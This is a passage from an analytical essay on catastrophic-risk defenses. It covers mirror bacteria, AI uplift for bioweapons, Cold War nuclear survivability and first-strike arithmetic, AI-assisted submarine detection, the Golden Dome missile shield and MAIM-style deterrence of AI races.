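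Mirror bacteria may be less dangerous than in the worst case. They could digest fewer nutrients, although The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out that the lack of predators might make up for this and that engineers could adapt them to common foods. Their reversed molecules could also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells, according to British scientific advisers cited in KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that such organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Nobody can settle by experiment how dangerous mirror bacteria would be without creating them.

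If the fears about mirror bacteria are right, most of the arithmetic above would no longer apply. People would breathe in bacteria from soil and dust as well as from each other, so reducing transmission between people would not end the outbreak. Only the wearer's own mask would help, so the combined protection factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Respirators would not protect crops or livestock. Ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which would probably not read mirror DNA, so detection would require other methods such as mass spectrometry.

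Snyder-Beattie says he is less confident here. He would add masks with higher protection factors, and he wants people to be able to turn ordinary buildings into clean rooms within two weeks, for example by filtering the air with household insulation. He proposes spending $5–10 million a year to test whether a randomly chosen group could do this. He also suggests filling buildings with triethylene glycol, an industrial vapor that seems to kill microbes and to be safe to breathe. These ideas still need testing, and none has yet protected a town. Carl Shulman, who proposed similar defenses earlier, guessed that some rich countries could live under the strictest laboratory precautions if they had years of warning, but only by mobilizing most of their economic output, as in the Second World War.

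Prevention looks much easier, because building a mirror bacterium would take a long and expensive scientific program, and few laboratories have the skills. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore treat countermeasures as limited fallbacks and urge American officials to begin work on laws and treaties now, because these take a long time. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the inclusion of mirror organisms in a footnote to the new American funding ban. The Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund work aimed at creating them, and in March 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called for a global forum to agree on limits, according to ECOticias. But funding restrictions do not stop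 researchers who have other sources of money, and Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against the research.

### Does AI change the balance?

AI could increase the number of people able to make a pathogen, and the estimate of 0.03 attackers above depends on that number. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that some AI systems without safeguards already outscore experts on many virology tests, and they fear that such systems could guide a group like Aum Shinrikyo through work it could not do alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices.

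Written tests are poor evidence about laboratory work, because much of the difficulty is in the hands-on steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. The tasks stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

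The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people across both groups finished the sequence. If AI had doubled the true completion rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The trial is also weak evidence about people with some training, who might need help with only one or two steps. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

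AI may also help defenders. Snyder-Beattie argues that if AI can redesign pathogens to evade screening, it should be at least as able to do the screening, since checking a result is usually easier than producing one. This is plausible for altered versions of known dangers but less convincing for truly new ones, because predicting from a sequence alone how an organism will behave in the human body may be as hard as designing it.

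### Does biology favor the attacker?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a self-spreading biological weapon would be hard to defend against, because a cure takes a long time to develop, the pathogen multiplies in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments should restrict access to AI systems capable of engineering such weapons.

Like Sotos's argument, this one is strong against medicines but weaker against barriers. A filter stops particles because of their physical properties, so changing a virus's genes does not by itself get it through. Snyder-Beattie's case for barriers rests on this point. Every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest entrance to guard, since people cannot stop breathing and rich countries have already controlled most diseases that travel by water. Barriers installed in advance also do not depend on developing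 a cure before an outbreak spreads.

The case for defense depends on assumptions that do not always hold. Many poor countries have not controlled waterborne disease, and respirators do not protect against insect-borne infections. People would probably wear masks if infection were likely to kill them, as Snyder-Beattie assumes, but not if the pathogen seemed mild. An attacker can also strike before the equipment exists. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most of their key workers, so few of the barriers that might contain a wildfire pandemic were in place at that time.

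Barriers could plausibly take the advantage away from an attacker who uses a respiratory pathogen that spreads between people, provided that governments pay for them in advance. Some of the remaining doubts are cheap to test. Esvelt proposes installing far-UVC lamps at many sites of one organization, switching them on at a randomly chosen half of them, and testing the occupants for common infections over a year.

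## How did survivable nuclear forces remove the reward for striking first?

During the Cold War, either of two hostile states could have devastated civilization, and nobody found a way to block nuclear missiles as filters and respirators block some other attacks. The rivalry came close to Bostrom's "safe first strike", in which powerful actors have both the means and a reason to attack. The superpowers kept the means, but they weakened the reason by putting part of their arsenals where a surprise attack could not reach it, so neither could expect to escape retaliation.

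### How fear alone could start a war

In the 1950s many Western commentators thought that once both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued instead that a state deters an attack only with the weapons it could still use afterward. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that only a direct hit could destroy, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

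Schelling (1980), an economist who first analyzed the problem in the late 1950s, compared two sides whose weapons could not survive an attack to gunfighters in a Western, whose only reasonable hope is to shoot first. He also used the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

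The table gives the value Schelling assigned to each outcome for one side. The other side's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Strike | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither would attack a rival it fully trusted. But suppose a government believes there is a probability p that the other side will strike. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) − 0.5p and striking is worth 0.5(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is below one half. If a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, waiting is better only if

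p < 1 − h.

At h = 0.9, a 10 percent suspicion is enough to make attack the better choice, although both sides still prefer peace.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk" and argued that governments should choose weapons that raise it. Suppose both sides have forces that would survive any attack, so that war is worth −1 to each however it starts. Striking then yields −1 for certain, while waiting yields more on average unless the enemy is certain to attack. The critical risk is therefore 100 percent, and a government does better to wait even if it thinks an attack is very likely.

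Schelling also asked whether suspicion would feed on itself as each side worried about what the other feared. He found that it would not do so between two calculating governments that both know the risks. If the chance of an irrational or mistaken attack is already above the threshold, both sides attack. Otherwise, the extra rounds of suspicion make no difference. But fear can feed on itself when warning systems can err. A system that misses fewer real attacks will usually raise more false alarms. If each side responds to danger by making its system more sensitive, each becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which increases the danger to the other. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he therefore called for forces that would not have to fire as soon as a warning came.

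### Counting the weapons that survive

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in places its enemy knows. The enemy aims two warheads at each, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A missile survives only if both warheads fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so on average 40 missiles survive.

Forty surviving warheads might not be enough to deter an attack. Pentagon analysts estimated in the 1960s that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens, so 40 would kill fewer. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered well from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. He thought its leaders might risk a smaller loss if they feared a disastrous defeat or an American attack. Surviving the attack was also only one of six hurdles he listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate safely and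 affordably in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy targets that might be sheltered.

Now add 20 submarines at sea that the enemy cannot find, each carrying 16 missiles.

| Warheads aimed at each land missile | Warheads the attacker uses | Land missiles left | Missiles left, with submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 520 |
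| 2 | 2,000 | 40 | 360 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 | 328 |

Without the submarines, the attacker can destroy nearly all the missiles by building more warheads, but with them, the third thousand warheads reduce the surviving force only from 360 missiles to 328, and no further increase can bring it below 320. The example is close to the American force of 1967, which had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, with many of the submarines at sea on any given day.

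Large numbers can also protect a force. In Schelling's example, each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile, and the victim needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively. An attacker would need about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to that level, 800 for a force of 400, and 2,400 for a force of 800. A treaty that held both sides to low numbers could therefore make a surprise attack easier and reward a side that secretly built a few hundred extra missiles.

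This argument depends on each missile carrying one warhead. The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union did the same a few years later. With ten warheads on each, 240 missiles could deliver the 2,400 warheads in Schelling's last case, so an attacker could destroy far more missiles than it used.

### Five ways to survive an attack

The superpowers tried or considered five main ways of keeping weapons usable after an attack. The ratings in this table are rough comparisons.

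| Method | How it works | Cost | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne alert | Armed bombers stay in the air | Very high | High, from crashes with bombs aboard |
| Hardened silos | Concrete protects missiles from all but very close hits | Moderate, and low to operate | Low |
| Mobile launchers | The enemy does not know where to aim | High, because of crews and guards | Moderate, from road accidents or theft |
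| Submarines | The ocean hides the missiles | High | Low to moderate, from collisions and difficult communication |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the enemy's arrive | Low, once a warning network exists | Very high, since a false alarm could start the war |

Wohlstetter noted that American bombers in 1956 spent only about 4 percent of their time in the air, and he expected that keeping a third of them aloft would be extremely expensive. Keeping armed bombers in the air was also dangerous. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* lists among the close calls a January 1961 accident in which a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through several of the steps that precede a detonation. The United States ended regular airborne alert flights in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland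 scattered plutonium.

A cheaper compromise was to launch bombers on a serious warning and have them turn back unless ordered to continue. Wohlstetter stressed the importance of this rule. If bombers instead kept going unless recalled, one crew that missed the message could start a war. Nobody can reliably recall a ballistic missile, so launching missiles on warning has no such safeguard.

Attacking missiles in silos is much less cost-effective than attacking bombers on open airfields. Wohlstetter estimated that one missile costing about $16 million could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the exchange favored the attacker by about ten to one. A silo forces the attacker to land a warhead very close, but it stays in one place, so it gives less protection as the enemy's aim improves.

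Mobile launchers avoid that problem but need guarding, because even a small group of armed men could threaten one on the road. A Soviet SS-25 missile weighed more than 100 tons and traveled with command, fuel, supply and security vehicles, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a study of American efforts to find such weapons.

Submarines were the hardest nuclear forces to find and also the hardest to send orders to. For most of the Cold War, the US Navy relied on its crews' discipline to prevent an unauthorized launch, rather than on unlock codes sent from shore. Schelling still welcomed submarine missiles because they seemed at the time to be suited mainly to hitting cities, and a weapon that cannot destroy the enemy's forces gives its owner no reason to fire first. He suggested that Americans should perhaps not even want to be the only ones who had them.

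Ellsberg applied the same test to unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to America's ability to retaliate. But they would be useful in an American first strike, so they would lower the Soviet Union's critical risk. The United States deployed such missiles anyway, in Britain, Italy and Turkey. President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the ones in Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

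### When both sides became secure

The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the first Minuteman silos became operational in 1962. The Soviet force was much weaker. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found that Soviet bombers were not on alert and that crews needed six to eight hours to load them. He called the bombers "sitting ducks". The United States began photographing Soviet bases from satellites that year. For a few years the United States might have been able to destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force in a surprise attack, although no American leader could have been sure of destroying all of it.

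During the 1960s the Soviet Union built many more missiles, put them in hardened silos and cut their launch time from hours to minutes. Its Yankee-class submarines went to sea in the late 1960s, according to *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I*. The mid-1960s, when both sides are usually said to have gained a secure second-strike capability, is therefore about right for the United States and perhaps a few years early for the Soviet Union.

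In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles to 200 interceptors each, and later to 100. A defense of that size could not stop a full attack, but a larger one might have stopped the 40 missiles left after a first strike.

### Deterrence without defense

Survivable forces protected weapons but left cities exposed. Schelling pointed out that a defense with a 50 percent chance of saving Chicago would be discouraging, but one that saved a large fraction of the bombers might be more than enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter knew of no reliable way to prevent enormous damage to American cities in a surprise attack. He thought civil defense and similar measures might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million if war came by accident.

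A state planning a first strike faces the same problem as a defender against many attackers, because it has to defend itself against every weapon it fails to destroy. Even if it had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of the 360 surviving missiles in the example, the chance of stopping all of them would be only about 3 percent. Nuclear weapons make it easy to punish an attack and almost impossible to block one, so a state can deter others even though it cannot defend itself.

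In Bostrom's terms, survivable nuclear forces removed the incentive to strike first in a Type-2a vulnerability but left the capability, which peaked at some 70,000 warheads. This happened without a world government or any great increase in policing. But the incentive would return if either side learned to find and destroy the other's hidden weapons, and nothing would limit the damage if deterrence failed for some other reason.

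As in the easy-nukes case, deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction. The threat of retaliation changes the payoffs only for an actor who values what retaliation would destroy. Someone who would rather die destroying a rival's cities than live alongside that rival prefers to strike whatever the other side does and however many submarines it has.

Wohlstetter warned that alertness, dispersal and mobility, which make a deliberate attack less attractive, also make an unintended one more likely.

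### How much was luck?

The most dangerous known moments came from crises and false alarms. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed training data into the live system.

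In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. His reasoning depended on the Soviet Union being able to retaliate after so small an attack. Survivable forces may have helped prevent a catastrophe here, although Petrov also distrusted the new satellite system.

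Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from this history. He considered three ways a war might have begun: a crisis that led directly to one, an accident or misperception, and a large conventional war that escalated. He concluded that the expected probability over the previous 66 years had been more than 50 percent.

Other estimates differ greatly. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, which compares them, lists 1.4 percent a year for Lundgren and 0.02 to 0.5 percent for the engineer Martin Hellman. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how leaders might mistake a false alarm for an attack, and its estimates run as high as 7 percent a year. These differences matter over a lifetime. At 1 percent a year, the chance of living for 80 years without a nuclear war is only about 45 percent.

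The absence of a nuclear war does not settle how high the yearly risk has been. At a constant 7 percent a year, the chance of getting through 66 years without one would be under 1 percent, so a risk that high throughout is very unlikely. At 1.4 percent the chance would be 39 percent, and at 0.5 percent it would be 72 percent. Since 72 percent is less than twice 39 percent, the peaceful record is only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one. The choice between them depends mostly on how close the near misses came to war, and Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about that even though both took part in the Cuban missile crisis.

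Two political scientists doubted that careful engineering kept the peace. Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence is easy, because no prize is worth losing even a few cities and leaders know they can never be sure of destroying every enemy weapon. John Mueller argued that the great powers would probably have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons, since they remembered the last one and were fairly content with its outcome.

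The early Cold War supports both of them to some extent. The United States did not attack while the Soviet force was vulnerable, even though officials studied a surprise strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Steward (2017), a US Air Force officer, found in a preliminary review of data on past wars that nuclear weapons seem to deter better than conventional forces alone. This is only weak evidence against Mueller, because few states have had nuclear weapons and those states differ from others in many ways.

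Mueller's argument also does little to address the first-strike problem. In Schelling's table, both sides already prefer peace and war comes from fear, so evidence that the superpowers wanted peace does not prove that vulnerable forces would have been safe. Waltz's argument is stronger here, because a leader who expects to lose several cities even after a successful surprise attack has little to gain from one. But it applies to leaders who have time to think, and after a launch warning they might have only minutes.

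### Could the submarines hide?

The security of the Soviet force depended partly on its submarines, which were easier to find than most analysts believed. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within range of American targets. The United States could detect them from hundreds of miles away with microphones on the seabed and send attack submarines toward them. The attack submarines sometimes followed them for an entire patrol, and at least three times in 1970 they collided with submarines they were trailing. By contrast, *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I* says that Soviet Yankee-class submarines could slip through in peacetime and then hide in the ocean.

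In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, where its own navy could guard them. The US Navy still hunted them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had been confident he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. Soviet leaders apparently took the threat seriously. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) found that American officials had often said Moscow expected attacks on these submarines.

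Even very good tracking would not have made a first strike safe. If ten Soviet submarines were at sea and American forces had a 90 percent chance of sinking each before it could fire, the chance of sinking all ten would be about 35 percent. On average, one submarine would survive, with 16 or more missiles. The United States would also have had to destroy the silos, bombers and mobile launchers at the same time. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* takes no position on whether such an attack could have succeeded at any particular date. The American advantage also shrank before the Cold War ended. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

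## Could new technology make a first strike look safe again?

By the end of the Cold War, each superpower could count on some of its warheads surviving any attack. Bostrom imagines a history in which technology did not allow this. In that history, navies could easily track missile submarines. Nuclear weapons were more fragile, so each explosion destroyed other weapons over a much wider area. Missile launches were very hard to detect, so a victim could not save its missiles by firing them on warning. Whoever attacked first would come through fairly unscathed, or at least expect to, so mutual fear could easily lead to all-out war.

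The world does not fully meet any of these conditions, but it has moved toward them since 1991. The change is greatest for missiles in silos, although the silos have not become weaker.

### Silos and accuracy

A warhead's blast can crush a silo only within a certain radius. Bostrom's counterfactual widens that radius, and better guidance has a similar effect because it brings the warhead closer to the silo. The radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving a warhead's miss distance helps the attacker as much as making the explosion eight times as large.

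In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making it possible again to disarm a nuclear rival with a counterforce strike, an attack on its nuclear forces. In their Belfer Center policy brief on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. The table applies both figures to 200 silos, assuming that warheads succeed or fail independently.

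| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left, 1985 accuracy | Silos left, 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

During the Cold War, planners could not simply aim more warheads at a target, because the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next, an effect called fratricide. Lieber and Press think this problem has gone, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. They argue that warheads now fail because they malfunction, not because they miss. A warhead that breaks down in flight does not explode near the target, so a second can follow it safely. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful and burst high enough to cause little fallout. A leader who would refuse to kill tens of millions of civilians might be more willing to order an attack that killed far fewer.

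A 2018 letter to an American Physical Society newsletter accepted the technical point about silos but doubted that it had changed the strategic situation. Silo missiles were never the whole nuclear force, and a country can fire them before the attack lands. But a government with vulnerable silos has more reason to launch on warning, which brings back the danger of false alarms.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

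Accuracy is useless against a weapon that the attacker cannot find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made hiding much harder. They modeled how well such sensors could watch North Korea's roads and found that its mobile missiles were very exposed. But Ludvik points out that they admit in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

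Their evidence on submarines is older, because navies keep current capabilities secret. They rely on how well the United States tracked Soviet submarines in the Cold War. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that the argument gives no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American submarines. The objection seems right, because the US Navy's ability to follow noisy submarines through narrow passages is weak evidence about quiet ones that sail straight into the open ocean.

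The newer debate is about whether AI could find submarines that earlier methods missed. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discussed this in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Winter-Levy says the most plausible method would combine many weak signals. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic detector the steel hull, and a radar satellite the wake. A network of underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

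He expects the physics to limit how much this can achieve. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and commercial shipping is making it noisier while submarines become quieter. The network would need an enormous number of drones, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. The enemy can also play recordings of submarines to create false targets. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

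Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Governments already have far more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers, whose appearance and speed are well known. An attacker would not need an exact position, since it could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, and narrowing that area would save warheads. But the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive launchers faster, or move them under cloud and at night.

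The attacker also has to find everything at once. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 200 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of sinking all ten submarines is about 90 percent, but the chance of destroying the whole force is only about 12 percent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

This reasoning assumes that defenders have time to respond. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. A sudden lead would be dangerous mainly if the defender did not know about it. Even then, the leading state would need enough drones, attack submarines and warheads in position to use what its AI had found, and these take years to build.

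Analysts also disagree about whether AI would reveal more than it hides. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" among the breakthroughs that could destroy nuclear deterrence, along with AI that produces elaborate deceptions, which they call a "fog of war machine". According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist uses the same phrase but concludes that better deception may help deterrence survive. Both could be right about different kinds of deception, since hiding launchers makes a first strike harder, whereas faking or concealing an attack makes a mistaken launch more likely.

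### Warning and command

Bostrom's third condition, that launches can't be detected, is the furthest from being met. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars on the ground can track it afterward. The more likely danger is that an attacker would disable the warning system or delay the order to retaliate. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accuracy and sensing have made command networks especially vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to change the nuclear balance.

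A government planning such an attack could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some states have command bunkers 700 meters underground. Retaliation may not require a surviving leader. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case the country is destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, built in the Cold War, was designed to trigger retaliation automatically in the same situation.

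### Who has to believe it?

An attacker would need to be almost certain of success. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's assessment of where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that optimists go further, arguing, much as Waltz did, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. There is some historical support for this view. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming smaller nuclear states in several crises but have never done it, although allies, geography and the fear of conventional war also held them back.

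The potential victim may act on much weaker evidence. A government that thinks there is a one in ten chance that its launchers are exposed might put them on higher alert, give commanders authority to fire, or rely on launch on warning. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarizes her guests' view that AI could bring arms races, riskier postures and very short response times even if deterrence holds. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgment. Petrov's distrust of the satellite system in 1983 may have prevented a war.

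This asymmetry weakens Lieber and Press's main policy advice. They want the United States to avoid cutting its arsenal, because smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets, and to improve its counterforce weapons, because these could deter enemies or limit the damage if war came. They acknowledge that rivals may respond with arms races and dangerous deployments, but they think an arms race is nearly inevitable anyway, since ordinary military operations already depend on precise weapons and good sensors. They are probably right about the sensors. But by Ellsberg's test, if the United States adds counterforce weapons, a rival needs less suspicion of an attack before striking first becomes its better choice.

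### When a weak shield is dangerous

Missile defense can have the same effect. A country might have 200 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead, while its rival has 400 warheads. The country could face all 400, or only those left after it struck first.

| Rival's warheads left to fire | Interceptors per warhead | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (no first strike) | 0.5 | 300 |
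| 100 | 2 | 25 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.02 |

The shield stops a quarter of a full attack, which would not save the country. Against a retaliation by 20 warheads, it has about a 98 percent chance of stopping them all. The rival can see that the shield is most useful to a country that attacks first, even if its builders don't plan to. The rival can respond by building more warheads, launching earlier, or adding decoys. If each of the 20 warheads traveled with nine decoys that the defender could not tell from the real one, there would be one interceptor per object, and ten warheads would hit.

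The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited interceptors, kept this problem in check. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that would rely partly on weapons in space. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over the shield, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The United States later abandoned the plan, and in 2002 it left the treaty to build a small system against countries such as North Korea. Russia has since worked on weapons that avoid interceptors, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

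### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. The first stage is much more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that it will connect existing systems to deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on US leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready.

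General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress had appropriated roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026. The largest expense would be interceptors in orbit, which the budget office estimates could cost more than $700 billion, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors unless the price is acceptable.

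Defending with space interceptors is expensive because they circle the Earth while a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so most of them are out of range during a launch. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society panel that found the defender might need at least 1,600 interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile. He multiplies this by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. That total is probably too high, because the same satellites could cover launches from different regions, but the ratio applies to missiles fired together from one area. If each extra missile costs $100 million, a defender could match it at equal cost only if each interceptor cost about $60,000, including launch into orbit.

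By November 2026 the program's future was in doubt. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reported Guetlein's warning that the program would probably end without more money. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, which calls the shield expensive, ineffective and destabilizing, reported that Senate appropriators had cut the fiscal 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion. Democrats, many of them skeptical of the program, were due to take control of Congress in January.

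The modest first stage might even help stability. Protecting leaders long enough to order retaliation is more like protecting bombers, which Schelling favored, than protecting cities. But Russia and China have to plan their forces many years ahead, and they cannot know whether the United States will stop there. They might build more warheads to counter a larger shield, even if Congress never funds it.

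### Contests without a second strike

A state might win some future contests without attacking anyone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. The challenges they list include new weapons of mass destruction and a race to claim resources beyond Earth. Such a race would create a security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to protect itself make the others less safe. A government that didn't want to dominate anyone might still rush to claim energy and materials in space, for fear that a rival who got there first would stay ahead permanently.

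Bostrom makes the related point that a new technology could give states an economic motive for a nuclear first strike, in addition to the fear that already tempts them, if it made land or raw materials much more valuable.

Faster technological progress would also leave governments less time to respond. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol eleven years after the first Soviet atomic test. At ten times that pace, governments would have about thirteen months to invent and build equivalent protection.

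Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that gained it first might develop missile defenses and ways to find submarines before its rivals could react, without doing anything that plainly justified a nuclear response. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this "strategic monopoly" from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a rival's infrastructure, that would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

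They argue that rivals can deter a bid for such a monopoly by threatening to sabotage it, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference with an AI system's training to physical attacks on data centers. They think the major powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. Like the 1972 treaty, the last two recommendations would require each state to leave something valuable exposed.

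A simple calculation shows why threatening sabotage is harder than threatening retaliation. Suppose winning the race is worth G to a state, sabotage would cost it C, and rivals would succeed with probability q. Racing is not worthwhile if

q > G / (G + C).

Suppose a state values winning at 10 and would count a wrecked data center as a loss of 1. Rivals would need about a 91 percent chance of successful sabotage to deter it. If it would instead lose 100 in a nuclear attack, about a 9 percent chance of that attack is enough. An unreliable nuclear threat can therefore still deter, but sabotage has to be close to certain or do damage well beyond the project itself. A state can also repair a data center or move its work underground.

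Critics also point out that MAIM relies on prevention, so a government has to act before it has suffered any harm. It would have to judge from espionage which of a rival's many AI projects was the dangerous one, and it could act against a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, raised such doubts soon after the proposal appeared.

The historical record of preventive attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries became nuclear powers. Governments have been more willing to attack weaker opponents, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The threat of preventive attack is least tested between nuclear-armed states,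 where an attack on a data center might itself start a nuclear war.

The case for sabotage also depends on the argument about submarines. If Stefanick is right, a nuclear power that lost an AI race would have much less influence but would probably survive, so its leaders would have less reason to risk a war to stop a rival from winning.

### What arms control would have to add

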